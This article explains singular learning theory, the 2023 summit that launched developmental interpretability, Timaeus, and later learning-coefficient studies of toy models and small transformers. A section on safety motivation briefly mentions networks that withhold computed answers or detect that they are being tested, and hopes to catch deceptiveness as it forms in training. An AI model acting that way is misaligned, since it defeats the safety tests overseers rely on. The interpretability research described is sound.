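# The 2023 Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit and the origins of developmental interpretability

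## What does singular learning theory say about how neural networks learn?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed with his students and collaborators. It describes learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. In June 2023 a two-week summit, held online and in Berkeley, brought mathematicians who work on the theory together with researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend. The summit led to developmental interpretability, a research plan for understanding a network by studying how its internal structure forms during training. Some of the people involved founded the research organisation Timaeus that October. The plan relies on one of Watanabe's theorems and on a guess about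 how far that theorem applies to the way engineers train networks in practice.

### Two ways to learn from data

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. The loss is the network's average error at a given setting of the parameters. The loss landscape is a picture in which every possible setting is a point on a map and the loss is the height of the ground there. There is one landscape for the training loss, which averages over the training examples, and another for the population loss, which averages over everything the source of the data could produce. The shape of the population loss landscape is mostly what matters in SLT.

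Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They start from random parameters, take a small random batch of examples, and work out which slight change to each parameter would lower the loss on that batch. They make the change and repeat the process with new batches, often millions of times. Training ends with one setting of the parameters, which is a single point on the map.

A Bayesian statistician instead begins with a prior, which assigns some probability to every setting of the parameters, and uses the data to reweight it. After n examples, the reweighted distribution, called the posterior, gives a setting w a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the training loss at w. Every setting keeps some share of the probability, and the shares change as n grows, whereas SGD moves from one setting to another. Calculating the posterior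 is infeasible for large networks. Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* describes the calculation as feasible with 7 parameters and out of the question with 7 billion. But it is much easier to prove things about the posterior than about SGD, and Watanabe's theorems are about the posterior.

### Where classical statistics breaks down

Textbook results about the posterior assume two conditions. Different parameters must always give different models, and any small change to the parameters must change the model's predictions to first order. The Fisher information matrix measures this sensitivity to small changes. Statisticians call a model regular if it meets both conditions and singular if it does not. Linear regression is normally regular. In a regular model, the posterior approaches an ever narrower bell curve around the single best parameter setting as data accumulates.

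Neural networks fail both conditions, as a single ReLU neuron shows. The neuron multiplies its input x by a weight w, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies that by a second weight q. With w = 2 and q = 3, an input of 1 gives 6, as it does with w = 6 and q = 1. The two settings agree on every input, because multiplying w by a positive number and dividing q by the same number doesn't change the function. The first condition therefore fails. When w is positive, the Fisher matrix has, up to a common factor, q² and w² on its diagonal and qw off it. Its determinant is then proportional to q²w² − (qw)², which is zero, so the matrix is degenerate and the second condition fails too. The degenerate direction is the one in which w and q are rescaled without changing the function.

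On its own, this rescaling would be little more than a nuisance. It is available almost everywhere in the landscape, so one could fix a convention for the size of w and ignore it. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who took up SLT a few years before the summit, conceded this to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. He said the subject is interesting because different regions of the landscape have different kinds of degeneracy.

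Suppose the same neuron should output zero for every input. Then q = 0 works with any w, and w = 0 works with any q, so the best settings form a cross. At the centre, where both weights are zero, either one can change without changing the output, as long as the other stays at zero. Elsewhere on the cross, only one of them can. Geometers call a point like the centre a singularity. No bell curve fits the posterior around it, however much data there is.

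### The learning coefficient

If parameters can be partly or wholly redundant, counting them is a poor way to measure how complex a solution is. SLT replaces the count with the learning coefficient, written λ, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold.

Murfet gave Filan two easy examples. Suppose a model has 10 parameters, and near some solution the loss looks like a sum of 10 squares, x₁² + … + x₁₀². The loss increases in every direction. The learning coefficient is half the number of squares, so λ = 5. Near another solution, suppose the loss looks like a sum of 8 squares. Moving in the remaining two directions doesn't change the loss, so the solution is a two-dimensional sheet of equally good settings, and λ = 4. The second solution is simpler in SLT's sense, although the model has 10 parameters in both cases.

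λ depends on how flat the loss is around its minimum as well as on how many directions change the loss, so it isn't simply half the number of those directions. With a single parameter w, losses of w² and w⁴ both have their only minimum at w = 0, so neither has a free direction. But λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, which is flatter near the minimum. A test based on curvature would class w as a free parameter for w⁴ and give λ = 0, because the second derivative of w⁴ is zero at the minimum.

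The exponent λ is defined by the volume of parameter space where the loss is within a small tolerance ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ. For a loss of w², the acceptable settings run from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, they run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. With a tolerance of 0.0001, these intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2, and the ratio between them grows as the tolerance shrinks. For a sum of 10 squares, the acceptable settings fill a 10-dimensional ball of radius ε^(1/2), whose volume is proportional to ε⁵, so λ is 5.

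In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to halve an already small error. They also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. A measure of complexity should have this property, because otherwise one could make a network look simpler by changing coordinates.

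Watanabe used a theorem from algebraic geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities, to handle real loss functions, which are not simple sums of squares. As Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, the theorem guarantees that near each best parameter setting there are new coordinates in which the loss, measured from its minimum, is a product of even powers. λ can then be calculated from the exponents, with a correction for how the change of coordinates stretches volume. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, and singularities can make it much smaller.

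Different solutions in the same landscape can have different values of λ. The value near a particular setting is called the local learning coefficient (LLC), which researchers later learned to estimate in trained networks.

### The free energy formula

Watanabe's central result connects λ to the posterior. Choose a region of the landscape around some solution. Its free energy F is minus the logarithm of the total weight the posterior gives the region, before one scales the weights to add up to 1. Low free energy therefore means high probability. The free energy formula is

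F = nL + λ log n + smaller terms.

Here n is the number of examples, L is the loss of the best setting in the region, λ is the learning coefficient there, and log is the natural logarithm. The first term reflects accuracy and the second reflects complexity.

A rough argument explains the formula. The posterior weights each setting by e^(−n × loss). Settings whose loss exceeds the regional best, L, by much more than 1/n hardly count, because their weights are exponentially smaller. Settings within about 1/n of the best each have a weight of about e^(−nL). So the region's total weight is about e^(−nL) times the volume of these settings, which is about n^(−λ) by the definition of λ. The negative logarithm of this product is nL + λ log n.

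The proof is much harder, partly because the data are random, so the training loss fluctuates around the population loss. Watanabe assumes, among other things, that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The kink in a ReLU can violate this assumption. The smaller terms include a term in log log n, which appears when solutions cross as they do at the centre of the neuron's cross, and a random term that stays bounded as n grows.

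When λ = d/2, the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to choose between models by weighing fit against the number of parameters. In a regular model, the complexity penalty is the same everywhere in the landscape, so it doesn't favor one setting over another. In a singular model it varies by region, so a comparison that statisticians normally make between separate models takes place within a single one, as Liam Carroll's tutorial *DSLT 2. Why neural networks obey Occam's razor* describes. "Simple" here means low λ and has little to do with the network's number of parameters.

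### A worked example, and what a phase transition is

Suppose a network has two candidate solutions. Solution A has loss 0.05 and λ = 4. Solution B is more accurate and more complex, with loss 0.04 and λ = 5. Ignoring the smaller terms, the free energies are 0.05n + 4 log n for A and 0.04n + 5 log n for B. They are equal when 0.01n = log n, at about n = 647.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior odds |
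|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4 | 27.0 | 37 to 1 for A |
| 647 | 58.2 | 58.2 | even |
| 1,000 | 77.6 | 74.5 | 22 to 1 for B |
| 2,000 | 130.4 | 118.0 | about 240,000 to 1 for B |

With 100 examples, the posterior strongly favours A, the less accurate solution. B's advantage in loss is 0.01 per example, which adds up to just 1, while the penalty for its extra complexity is log 100, or 4.6. The advantage grows in proportion to n and the penalty only logarithmically, so the posterior must eventually favour B. This shift comes only from having more data, since the solutions and the source of the data stay the same.

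This switch is a phase transition in SLT's sense. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a critical sample size at which two regions swap places in the ranking by posterior probability. The change in the example is more gradual than the word "transition" may suggest. The odds are still 3.4 to 1 for A at n = 500 and only 3.7 to 1 for B at n = 800. As in the table, the preferred region usually changes from one with higher loss and lower complexity to one with lower loss and higher complexity.

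Watanabe proved the formula for n tending to infinity, but a phase transition happens at some finite n, where the smaller terms might matter a great deal. Murfet told Filan that this made scepticism reasonable, even about toy systems, until someone checked.

Chen and colleagues tested this in a tiny network that compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions. One can draw its weights as six arrows in the plane, and in the best solutions the arrowheads form regular polygons. The network has 18 parameters. For the hexagon, only rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions affect the loss and λ = 8.5. The pentagon leaves out one feature, which frees three more parameters and lowers λ to 7, but its loss is higher (0.069 against 0.048). Using the free energy formula, they predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at around 600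 examples. When they sampled from the posterior, the switch appeared between 600 and 700. The agreement is good, but this is one very small model, and below 400 examples they had trouble telling which polygon a sample belonged to.

### From the posterior to a training run

These results describe how a probability distribution over all possible settings shifts as data accumulates. A trained network is a single setting, which SGD reached in small steps from one random start. Training progress is also measured in steps, often over a fixed dataset, rather than in number of examples as in the theorem. If a ridge of high loss separates A from B, the posterior can switch from one to the other at n = 647 while a training run that began near A stays there. Chen and colleagues state that there is no necessary relation between transitions of the posterior and transitions during training.

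The same landscape governs both Bayesian learning and SGD, so one can still expect them to resemble each other, as Murfet does. But he told Filan that the move from one to the other is "not a theoretically justified step at this point", and mathematicians had still not justified it by 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the theory as applying exactly to Bayesian learning but not directly to SGD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls the theory's link to the stages observed in SGD training conjectural.

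## What happened at the summit, and what research plan came out of it?

### How the two groups met

Murfet came to SLT from pure mathematics. He had worked on algebraic geometry for decades and on logic for some years when AlphaGo and an early paper on how predictably networks improve with scale convinced him that deep learning might have real scientific content. He told AXRP that Watanabe's first textbook then "seemed designed to nerd-snipe me", because it used geometry to do statistics. He thought this couldn't possibly work, closed the book, and came back to it later. Hardly anyone outside Watanabe's circle in Japan was studying the theory. Murfet had a few students in Melbourne and a weekly seminar, which meets in the online game Roblox.

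Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, raised the question about alignment. He had been interested in the mathematics since at least May 2021, the date of his slides *Singular Information Geometry*. He emailed Murfet to ask whether SLT was relevant to alignment, got no reply, and wrote again. Murfet answered that it was not. The alignment research Murfet could follow was the most mathematical part, by people such as Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, and it seemed far from statistics.

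He changed his mind partly because he already half believed in the problem. He had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on the difficulty of controlling capable machines, and had considered the problem serious but not urgent because AI didn't work. Now he thought it would, which also weakened his reason for doing mathematics. He wanted to bring results forward by years or decades, and there is less point in that if a machine will soon produce the same results for a few cents of electricity.

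By mid-2023 Murfet had a rough idea that the phases SLT describes might do for neural networks what developmental biology does for organisms. Gietelink Oldenziel worked on it with Murfet's students and with Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, who both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam. Hoogland had co-founded a health-tech startup before moving into AI safety, and had been blogging about SLT and generalisation since January. Van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm.

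### Two weeks in June

*Singularities against the Singularity* (2023) publicly announced the summit in April. The summit's stated aims were to teach alignment researchers the theory, start collaborations, and develop tools. The speakers it named included Murfet, Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, the Melbourne statistician Susan Wei, and Shaowei Lin, who had written one of the few doctoral theses on SLT outside Japan. Timaeus, which Murfet, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and van Wingerden founded that autumn, counts the summit among the conferences it organised.

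The first week, called the Primer, ran online from 19 to 23 June and was meant to be accessible to anyone with a technical undergraduate degree. The lectures covered thermodynamics, catastrophe theory, algebraic geometry and SLT. There were also sessions on experiments and introductions to alignment and to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) advertised a live stream from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute in Berkeley.

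In the second week participants met in Berkeley for research talks and collaboration. The main topic was the geometry behind the toy model of superposition, the small network whose pentagons and hexagons Chen and colleagues later analysed. The organisers also planned a weekend hackathon to build new SLT tools. The April announcement gives 2 July as the last day, while Lin gives 1 July. Lin's notice lists two venues for the second week, the Rose Garden Inn and Atlantis on Piedmont Avenue.

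Filan, the host of AXRP, took a week off to listen to the lectures and can be heard on the recordings asking what he calls basic questions. He brought up the event a year later in AXRP's *38.2* (2024), and Hoogland said running such events was part of an outreach strategy, along with giving talks and approaching individual researchers about their own agendas.

### The recordings and their companions

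The organisers recorded more than 20 hours of lectures. Watanabe argued in a keynote that phase transitions of the posterior dominate learning in modern networks.

The lectures on the theory came in two series, "SLT High" and "SLT Low". Roughly, the High lectures taught people to reason with the theory, and the Low lectures covered the proofs. According to Timaeus's reading list *Learn about SLT*, High 1 showed how to use the free energy formula to think about the learning process, and High 3 built intuition for the learning coefficient. High 4 reported preliminary work on the toy model of superposition.

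Low 4 showed where the λ log n term comes from. Leon Lang, a doctoral student in Amsterdam, wrote up one of its slides in a short note, *Zeta Functions in Singular Learning Theory*. Let K(w) be the population loss at w, measured from its minimum, and φ(w) the prior. The quantity to calculate is the total posterior weight

Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw,

whose negative logarithm is the free energy. (The nL term has gone because K is measured from the minimum, and the random fluctuations of the training loss have gone too.) This integral is hard to do directly. The trick is to ask how much prior probability sits at each height t of the landscape. Call this density v(t). Then Z(n) is the integral of e^(−nt) v(t), so it is enough to know v. And one can recover v from another integral, the zeta function

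ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

which is the integral of t^z v(t). This one is manageable, because resolution of singularities turns K into a product of powers.

With a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1, the zeta function for the earlier one-parameter loss K = w² is the integral of w^(2z), which is 1/(2z + 1). It goes to infinity at z = −1/2. For K = w⁴, the zeta function is 1/(4z + 1), which goes to infinity at z = −1/4. The learning coefficients are these values without the minus signs, 1/2 and 1/4. A loss of q²w², whose minima form a cross, gives 1/(2z + 1)². This also goes to infinity at z = −1/2, but the square makes it a double pole, which produces the log log n term in the free energy.

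Liam Carroll, who had written his master's thesis under Murfet, wrote a longer companion, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*. He published its five posts between 16 and 24 June, the first three before the lectures began and the last just after the Primer ended. They start from the failure of classical statistics, work up to the free energy formula, and end with phase transitions in small two-layer ReLU networks. In the opening post, *DSLT 0* (2023), Carroll warned that Watanabe's theorems were rigorous but that their implications for modern deep learning, and for alignment, were "still speculative". He had meant to finish with a post on alignment, but the new research plan took its place.

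The organisers also promised extended lecture notes "soon", but these don't seem to have appeared. In its reading list, Timaeus directs newcomers to Carroll's posts and the recordings, and its *Latest News*, which runs to January 2026, has no entry for the notes.

### Developmental interpretability

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden, 2023) set out the research plan on 12 July, about ten days after the summit closed.

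Mechanistic interpretability usually starts from a finished network and looks for features (the concepts it represents) and circuits (the groups of weights that compute with them). The July plan was to watch this structure form during training, one phase transition at a time, much as an embryologist explains a body by tracing its development. Its two main examples were the toy model of superposition and the induction head, a component of language models that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and A appears again, the induction head predicts B. Olsson and colleagues had found in 2022 that these heads form during a short window of training.

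The post credits Naomi Saphra and others with earlier proposals to study networks over the course of training. Hoogland said in the comments that developmental interpretability differed mainly in its emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them.

The post gives three reasons for this emphasis. First, a handful of papers had shown that transitions exist. Second, transitions should be easy to find, because in physics some measurable quantities diverge at a transition. Third, they might be universal, much as the organs fit together in the same way in every mouse. Interpretability needs something similar to hold across networks if its findings are to carry over between them.

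The second and third reasons depend on divergences and universality classes, which are features of what physicists call second-order transitions, in which one state changes continuously into another. When the posterior shifts from a simple solution to a distant, more accurate one, as in the pentagon and hexagon case, the transition is first-order, meaning a jump between separate states. Lang asked Carroll in a comment whether most transitions that occur as data increases would be first-order. If so, the analogy with physics gives less reason to expect either easy detection or universality.

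The plan's central conjecture, which concerns the gap between the posterior and SGD, is that most of what deep learning researchers call phase transitions during training "are genuine phase transitions in the sense of SLT". The authors admitted that the conjecture's status was unclear. In physics, a phase transition happens to a large system, whereas a training run is more like the path of a single particle, which can't have a phase transition. They argued that there was still a connection because the posterior and SGD share a loss landscape. They also wrote that they had verified the details by hand in the toy model of superposition, a stronger claim than appeared in the paper on that model a few months later.

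Carroll had said that SLT couldn't easily explain transitions over SGD steps, since the theory deals with the number of examples instead. Lang replied that large language models are often trained on each piece of data only once, so the number of steps and the number of examples rise together. This narrows the gap between the theory and SGD training, though a training run can still get stuck where the posterior would not.

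### What it was supposed to do for safety

Many proposals for aligning AI depend on seeing inside a network, for instance to tell whether it is withholding an answer it has computed or detecting that it is being tested. The modest version of the plan was to detect when a network's structure changes during training, find which weights are involved, and relate the change to existing structure. People running safety tests or doing mechanistic interpretability would then know when and where to look. Ideally, developers could detect deceptiveness or another dangerous capability as it formed, and intervene or stop the training run.

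Hoogland and colleagues also had a more ambitious idea, by analogy with the Curry–Howard correspondence in logic, which identifies certain programs with a record of the steps that construct them. They hoped that the history of a network's transitions might similarly turn out to be a kind of program, whose content is what the network has learned about the world. They offered this as a guiding intuition and did not include it in the near-term plan.

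John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the post understated its case. He argued in a comment that a network changes slowly between transitions, so observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to react. Extrapolation fails at a transition, so in his view transitions are the moments that matter most for safety, however much of the network's structure forms in them. His argument is better than the post's in one respect, because it holds even if transitions are rare. But it assumes that transitions are fast, which SLT's definition of a transition does not require. Lang had pointed out to Carroll that in grokking, where a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, the "sudden" change often takes most of the training steps. It looks abrupt because researchers plot it on a logarithmic axis.

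Intervention also requires early warning. Mikhail Samin asked whether one could tell from a network what it was about to learn before the transition came. Murfet answered that performance on training and test data lags behind the transition, and that in the toy model the learning coefficient seemed to reveal a transition under way sooner than performance did. He didn't know whether this would be early enough to detect a structure as it starts to form.

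### Four ways to fail, and six months to find out

The authors listed the simplest ways in which the whole thing could turn out to be wrong:

- Too infrequent: only a small fraction of the important structures form in transitions. Induction heads might, while the network picks up nearly everything else gradually.
- Too frequent: some part of the weights is almost always in transition, and nobody can sort the transitions that matter from the rest.
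- Too large: each transition involves most of the network, so researchers have to interpret the whole thing again every time.
- Too isolated: important structures do form in transitions, but there is no way to put them together into an account of the finished network.

They had some evidence against the third. Li and colleagues (2021) had found that networks can perform very well even when training is restricted to a space of very few dimensions, and Gur-Ari and colleagues (2018) had found that a classifier with k categories learns mostly within a k-dimensional space. But a single direction in parameter space can change every weight at once, so this is weak evidence that a transition stays in one part of the network. The success of pruning, which deletes many of a network's weights without much loss of performance, is more relevant.

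Vanessa Kosoy later reviewed the post and called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment, but she doubted that phase transitions should be at the centre of it. She thought it mattered more that SLT might explain why networks generalise to new data, whether or not they learn in phases, because an alignment method is only useful if its effects carry over to new situations. She also thought the theory still lacked a link from Bayesian inference to SGD or some other feasible algorithm, and an account of what makes real network architectures special among singular models. In her view, SLT would be worth pursuing even if all four failures happened.

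*Towards Developmental Interpretability* proposed starting with six months of "sanity checks". The researchers would finish analyzing the toy model, do the same for induction heads, and then collect further examples, from vision to code, in which the trained network was known to contain circuits. In each case they would find transitions by tracking the losses, the learning coefficient and a related SLT quantity, the singular fluctuation, and save a copy of the network at each transition. They would try to sort the weights into those that describe the transition, those that control it and those that are irrelevant. Then they would analyze the saved copies with mechanistic interpretability methods and compare the results with the circuits in the final network. A second phase would develop finer measuring tools.

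The researchers planned to produce papers and expected to know by the end whether the idea "has legs". They set no figure for how much of a network's structure would have to form in transitions for the answer to be yes, which left much room for interpretation afterwards.

### Timaeus

The four authors had been planning an organisation since June, and on 22 October they announced it as Timaeus, named after Plato's dialogue. Murfet became research director and Hoogland executive director. Van Wingerden ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. They had just hired their first research assistants, and many of their listed collaborators were from the University of Melbourne.

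Timaeus received a $142,000 grant through Manifund, a charitable funding platform. The main backers were Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had earlier supervised Hoogland on a training programme, was also one of Timaeus's two advisers, along with David Dalrymple. Timaeus said that it could use another $500,000, and that it would try to raise $1 million to $5 million in spring 2024 if the research went well.

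More meetings followed the summit. At a workshop at the University of Amsterdam from 18 to 21 September, *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023), participants studied Lau and colleagues' new method for estimating learning coefficients in real networks. Zach Furman presented the paper, van Wingerden talked about computing the estimates in practice, and small groups then tried it themselves. There was a hackathon in Melbourne in October, and the summit's follow-up conference ran from 5 to 12 November at Wytham Abbey, near Oxford. In *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*, van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) offered free places, food and lodging, and told applicants that they didn't have to accept the arguments about AI risk to come.

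The founders acknowledged that this openness had a possible downside. A better understanding of how networks learn could help people build more capable ones, and so could recruiting scientists into alignment. Timaeus argued that scientists would take an interest in AI risk anyway as it became more visible, so the open questions were when they would start to contribute and on what. That is a reasonable reply about recruitment, but it doesn't address the research itself. For the research, the founders said they were taking advice and promised to have "institutional forms" for handling the risk by the end of the research sprint.

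The strongest criticism they knew of was that nobody could yet say how common phase transitions were in training, or whether the transitions were a good target for alignment. Ordinary measurements might miss many of them, so failing to see transitions would not prove they were rare. Timaeus proposed to start with small systems, where one can show definitively that transitions exist, and then move to larger ones.

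## Did networks turn out to develop in phase transitions?

Networks did develop in phase transitions in the toy model of superposition. In transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, researchers found a looser pattern of successive stages, many of them gradual. Both findings depend on a method for estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) in networks where the loss is too complicated to work out λ algebraically.

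### Measuring the learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues published the method in August 2023, two months after the summit. The idea is that a simple solution tolerates disturbance, so one can shake the trained parameters a little and see how far the loss rises:

1. Start at the trained parameters, w*.
2. Take a small random batch of data and move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, as in SGD.
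3. Add some random noise and a pull back towards w*, which gets stronger with distance.
4. Repeat the last two steps hundreds or thousands of times, noting the loss each time.
5. Average these losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by n/log n.

In symbols,

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average L(w) − L(w*)).

The noise keeps the parameters moving around w*. The time they spend near each setting is roughly proportional to e^(−aL), a flattened version of the posterior in which a is n/log n instead of n. For a loss of w², the average loss under this distribution is 1/(2a), and multiplying by a gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4a), which gives 1/4. These match the values of λ found by measuring volumes. In general, the average excess loss is about λ/a when n is large and the pull is weak.

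Checking the estimates requires networks whose λ is already known. In 2024 nobody had calculated λ for deep networks with nonlinear neurons, but Aoyagi had just published a formula for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated random linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched the formula. The estimates also matched when they started from parameters found by SGD instead of a known optimum. In a small ReLU network, the estimates were almost identical to those from a slower method that uses the whole dataset at every step. This is good evidence that the method works at scale, but only for networks that compute linear functions. Furman and Lau did not establish how accurate it is in large nonlinear networks.

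The estimate also depends on the settings. Steps that are too small don't spread the parameters out enough, so the estimate is too low, while steps that are too large can make it diverge. If the pull is weak, the parameters may escape to a better solution nearby, which can even make the estimate negative, but if it is strong, the result reflects the pull more than the landscape. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as sampling a region big enough to capture the minimum but not its neighbours. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the pull ad hoc and proposes a rival measure of volume that needs far fewer samples.

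The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) got stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough pull, but they found it surprising that the procedure worked far from a minimum and couldn't explain why. They also flattened the posterior more than the theory prescribes. Whether an estimate rises or falls during training is therefore safer to interpret than its exact value.

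### Staircases in the toy model

After confirming the switch from pentagon to hexagon in the posterior, Chen and colleagues tested whether SGD does anything similar. In one set of runs, they started SGD near a high-loss, four-sided solution to make transitions easier to see. In another, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100.

In both, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. It levelled off at values matching the losses of the polygons and their variants, which also dominate the posterior. Each drop in loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC, a pattern the researchers called "opposing staircases". One would expect this from the free energy formula.

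However, SGD never made the jump from pentagon to hexagon. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed only a one-way connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever SGD jumps between two solutions, the posterior also shifts between them at some number of examples. They found that this held for every jump they saw except possibly two, where their analysis was inconclusive.

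The staircases are weaker evidence for SLT than they look. Researchers studying deep linear networks already had an explanation for similar patterns that doesn't involve the posterior. In their account, gradient descent slows near a series of saddle points, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead down, and each saddle corresponds to a more complex function than the last. Furman and Lau saw the estimated LLC rise along such a path. So a rise in complexity as the loss falls doesn't by itself show that SGD behaves like Bayesian learning.

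### Stages in two small transformers

The next item on the July 2023 plan was the induction head. Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. It had two layers of attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier in a text. They estimated the LLC at many points in training, smoothed the curve, and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. This gave five stages. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

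| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token develop; the LLC falls |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| 5 | 17,000 onwards | The researchers found no significant change |

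The second network, with about 50,000 parameters, received pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. It also went through five stages. By step 1,000 it had learned to make the best guess possible without using the examples. Over the next 39,000 steps it learned to infer the rule from them. Over the next two stages, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at handling unusually large ones. They again found nothing in the last stage.

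Dividing a curve where it levels off will produce stages whether or not they mean anything, so the case that they are real depends on the other changes in the network. Hoogland and colleagues looked for these changes after finding the boundaries, which is less convincing than predicting them. But induction heads were already known, and the first four stages of the language model appeared in all five training runs with different random starts, as did all five stages of the regression model.

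The LLC also revealed boundaries that other measurements missed. Only two of the regression model's four boundaries were clearly visible in the loss, and standard measures of curvature showed just one. The language model's boundaries were even harder to see in the loss. This supports Timaeus's argument that a network can change internally even when its loss curve is smooth.

One detail was encouraging for early warning. The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to connect with each other during stage 2, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in what the heads attended to. However, the researchers found this with a measure designed for pairs of heads, and they already knew which heads to examine.

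### Why "stages" replaced "transitions"

A change that takes 39,000 steps is hard to call sudden. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be more gradual than in the toy model, with only brief pauses between them. So they used the pauses as boundaries and called the periods between them "developmental stages". *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses both this term and the older one, "phase transition".

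The revision makes the programme easier to defend but harder to test. The original question was how much of a network's structure forms in transitions. If stages cover the whole of training, the answer is trivially "all of it", because everything forms in some stage. Researchers can still ask whether the boundaries between stages separate changes that matter. For safety, slow change leaves developers more time to react, but there may be no particular moment when an alarm should go off.

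The LLC falls in the third stage of the language model and in the third and fourth stages of the regression model. In the regression model, this may be partly because many weights in a late layer shrink to zero, so the output stops depending on other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues pointed out that a lower LLC at the same loss reduces free energy, but said a full explanation was an open problem. The timing is hard to explain because, if two solutions have the same loss, the λ log n term favours the simpler one at every sample size. The posterior should therefore not start with the complex one and switch later, unless the formula's smaller terms matter. The delay must come from how SGD travels through the landscape, which the theory leaves out.

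### Inside the network

An LLC for the whole network can show that something has changed, but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) addressed this in the same small language model by varying the weights of one attention head at a time while holding the rest fixed.

The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. When a standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions: looking at the previous token, looking at the current token, continuing repeated patterns, or recalling common sequences. Among the second-layer heads, those with low values tended to follow simple rules, such as matching brackets, while those with high values had memorised more sequences, as one would hope from a measure of complexity. The final values alone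 weren't enough to sort the heads with confidence, so in this case the training history added information.

Researchers can also measure the loss on different data. At the end of training, the model's two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, the examples on which the model's predictions worsened most without this head did involve more punctuation and syntax.

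The method also led them to a circuit nobody had described. Early in training, heads in both layers memorise simple sequences separately. Later, some first-layer heads forget some of what they memorised and start passing information to the second layer, which handles harder patterns such as nested brackets. The first clue was an unexpected fall in these heads' LLC on text generated by a one-layer model. Tests that disabled heads or altered the signals between them supported the explanation. This is the best example so far of the July plan working, since researchers used a change in geometry to decide where to look and confirmed what they found with other methods.

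### Solutions that don't last

Some structures form and then disappear during training, so anyone who examines only the finished network will miss them. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a case in transformers with 2.65 million parameters in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. The task was again to infer a linear rule from examples, but all but one of the networks were trained on a fixed set of rules, ranging in size from a single rule to 32,768. The remaining network was trained on an unlimited supply.

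The networks could use two good strategies. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, works for any rule. Memorising the training rules and working out which one fits the examples is more accurate in training but fails on new rules. With an intermediate number of training rules, the networks first approached ridge regression and then drifted towards memorisation. Their error on new rules fell and then rose.

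Carroll and colleagues argued that explaining both the beginning and the end of this process requires a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that changes during training, as in the free energy formula. In their account, the general solution comes first because it is simpler, and the memorising solution replaces it later because it is more accurate. Their LLC estimates supported this. The case is a closer parallel to a Bayesian phase transition than most of the stages in the earlier transformers, because both competing solutions are known in advance. It also shows that a network can lose the ability to generalise as it moves from a simpler solution to a more accurate one.

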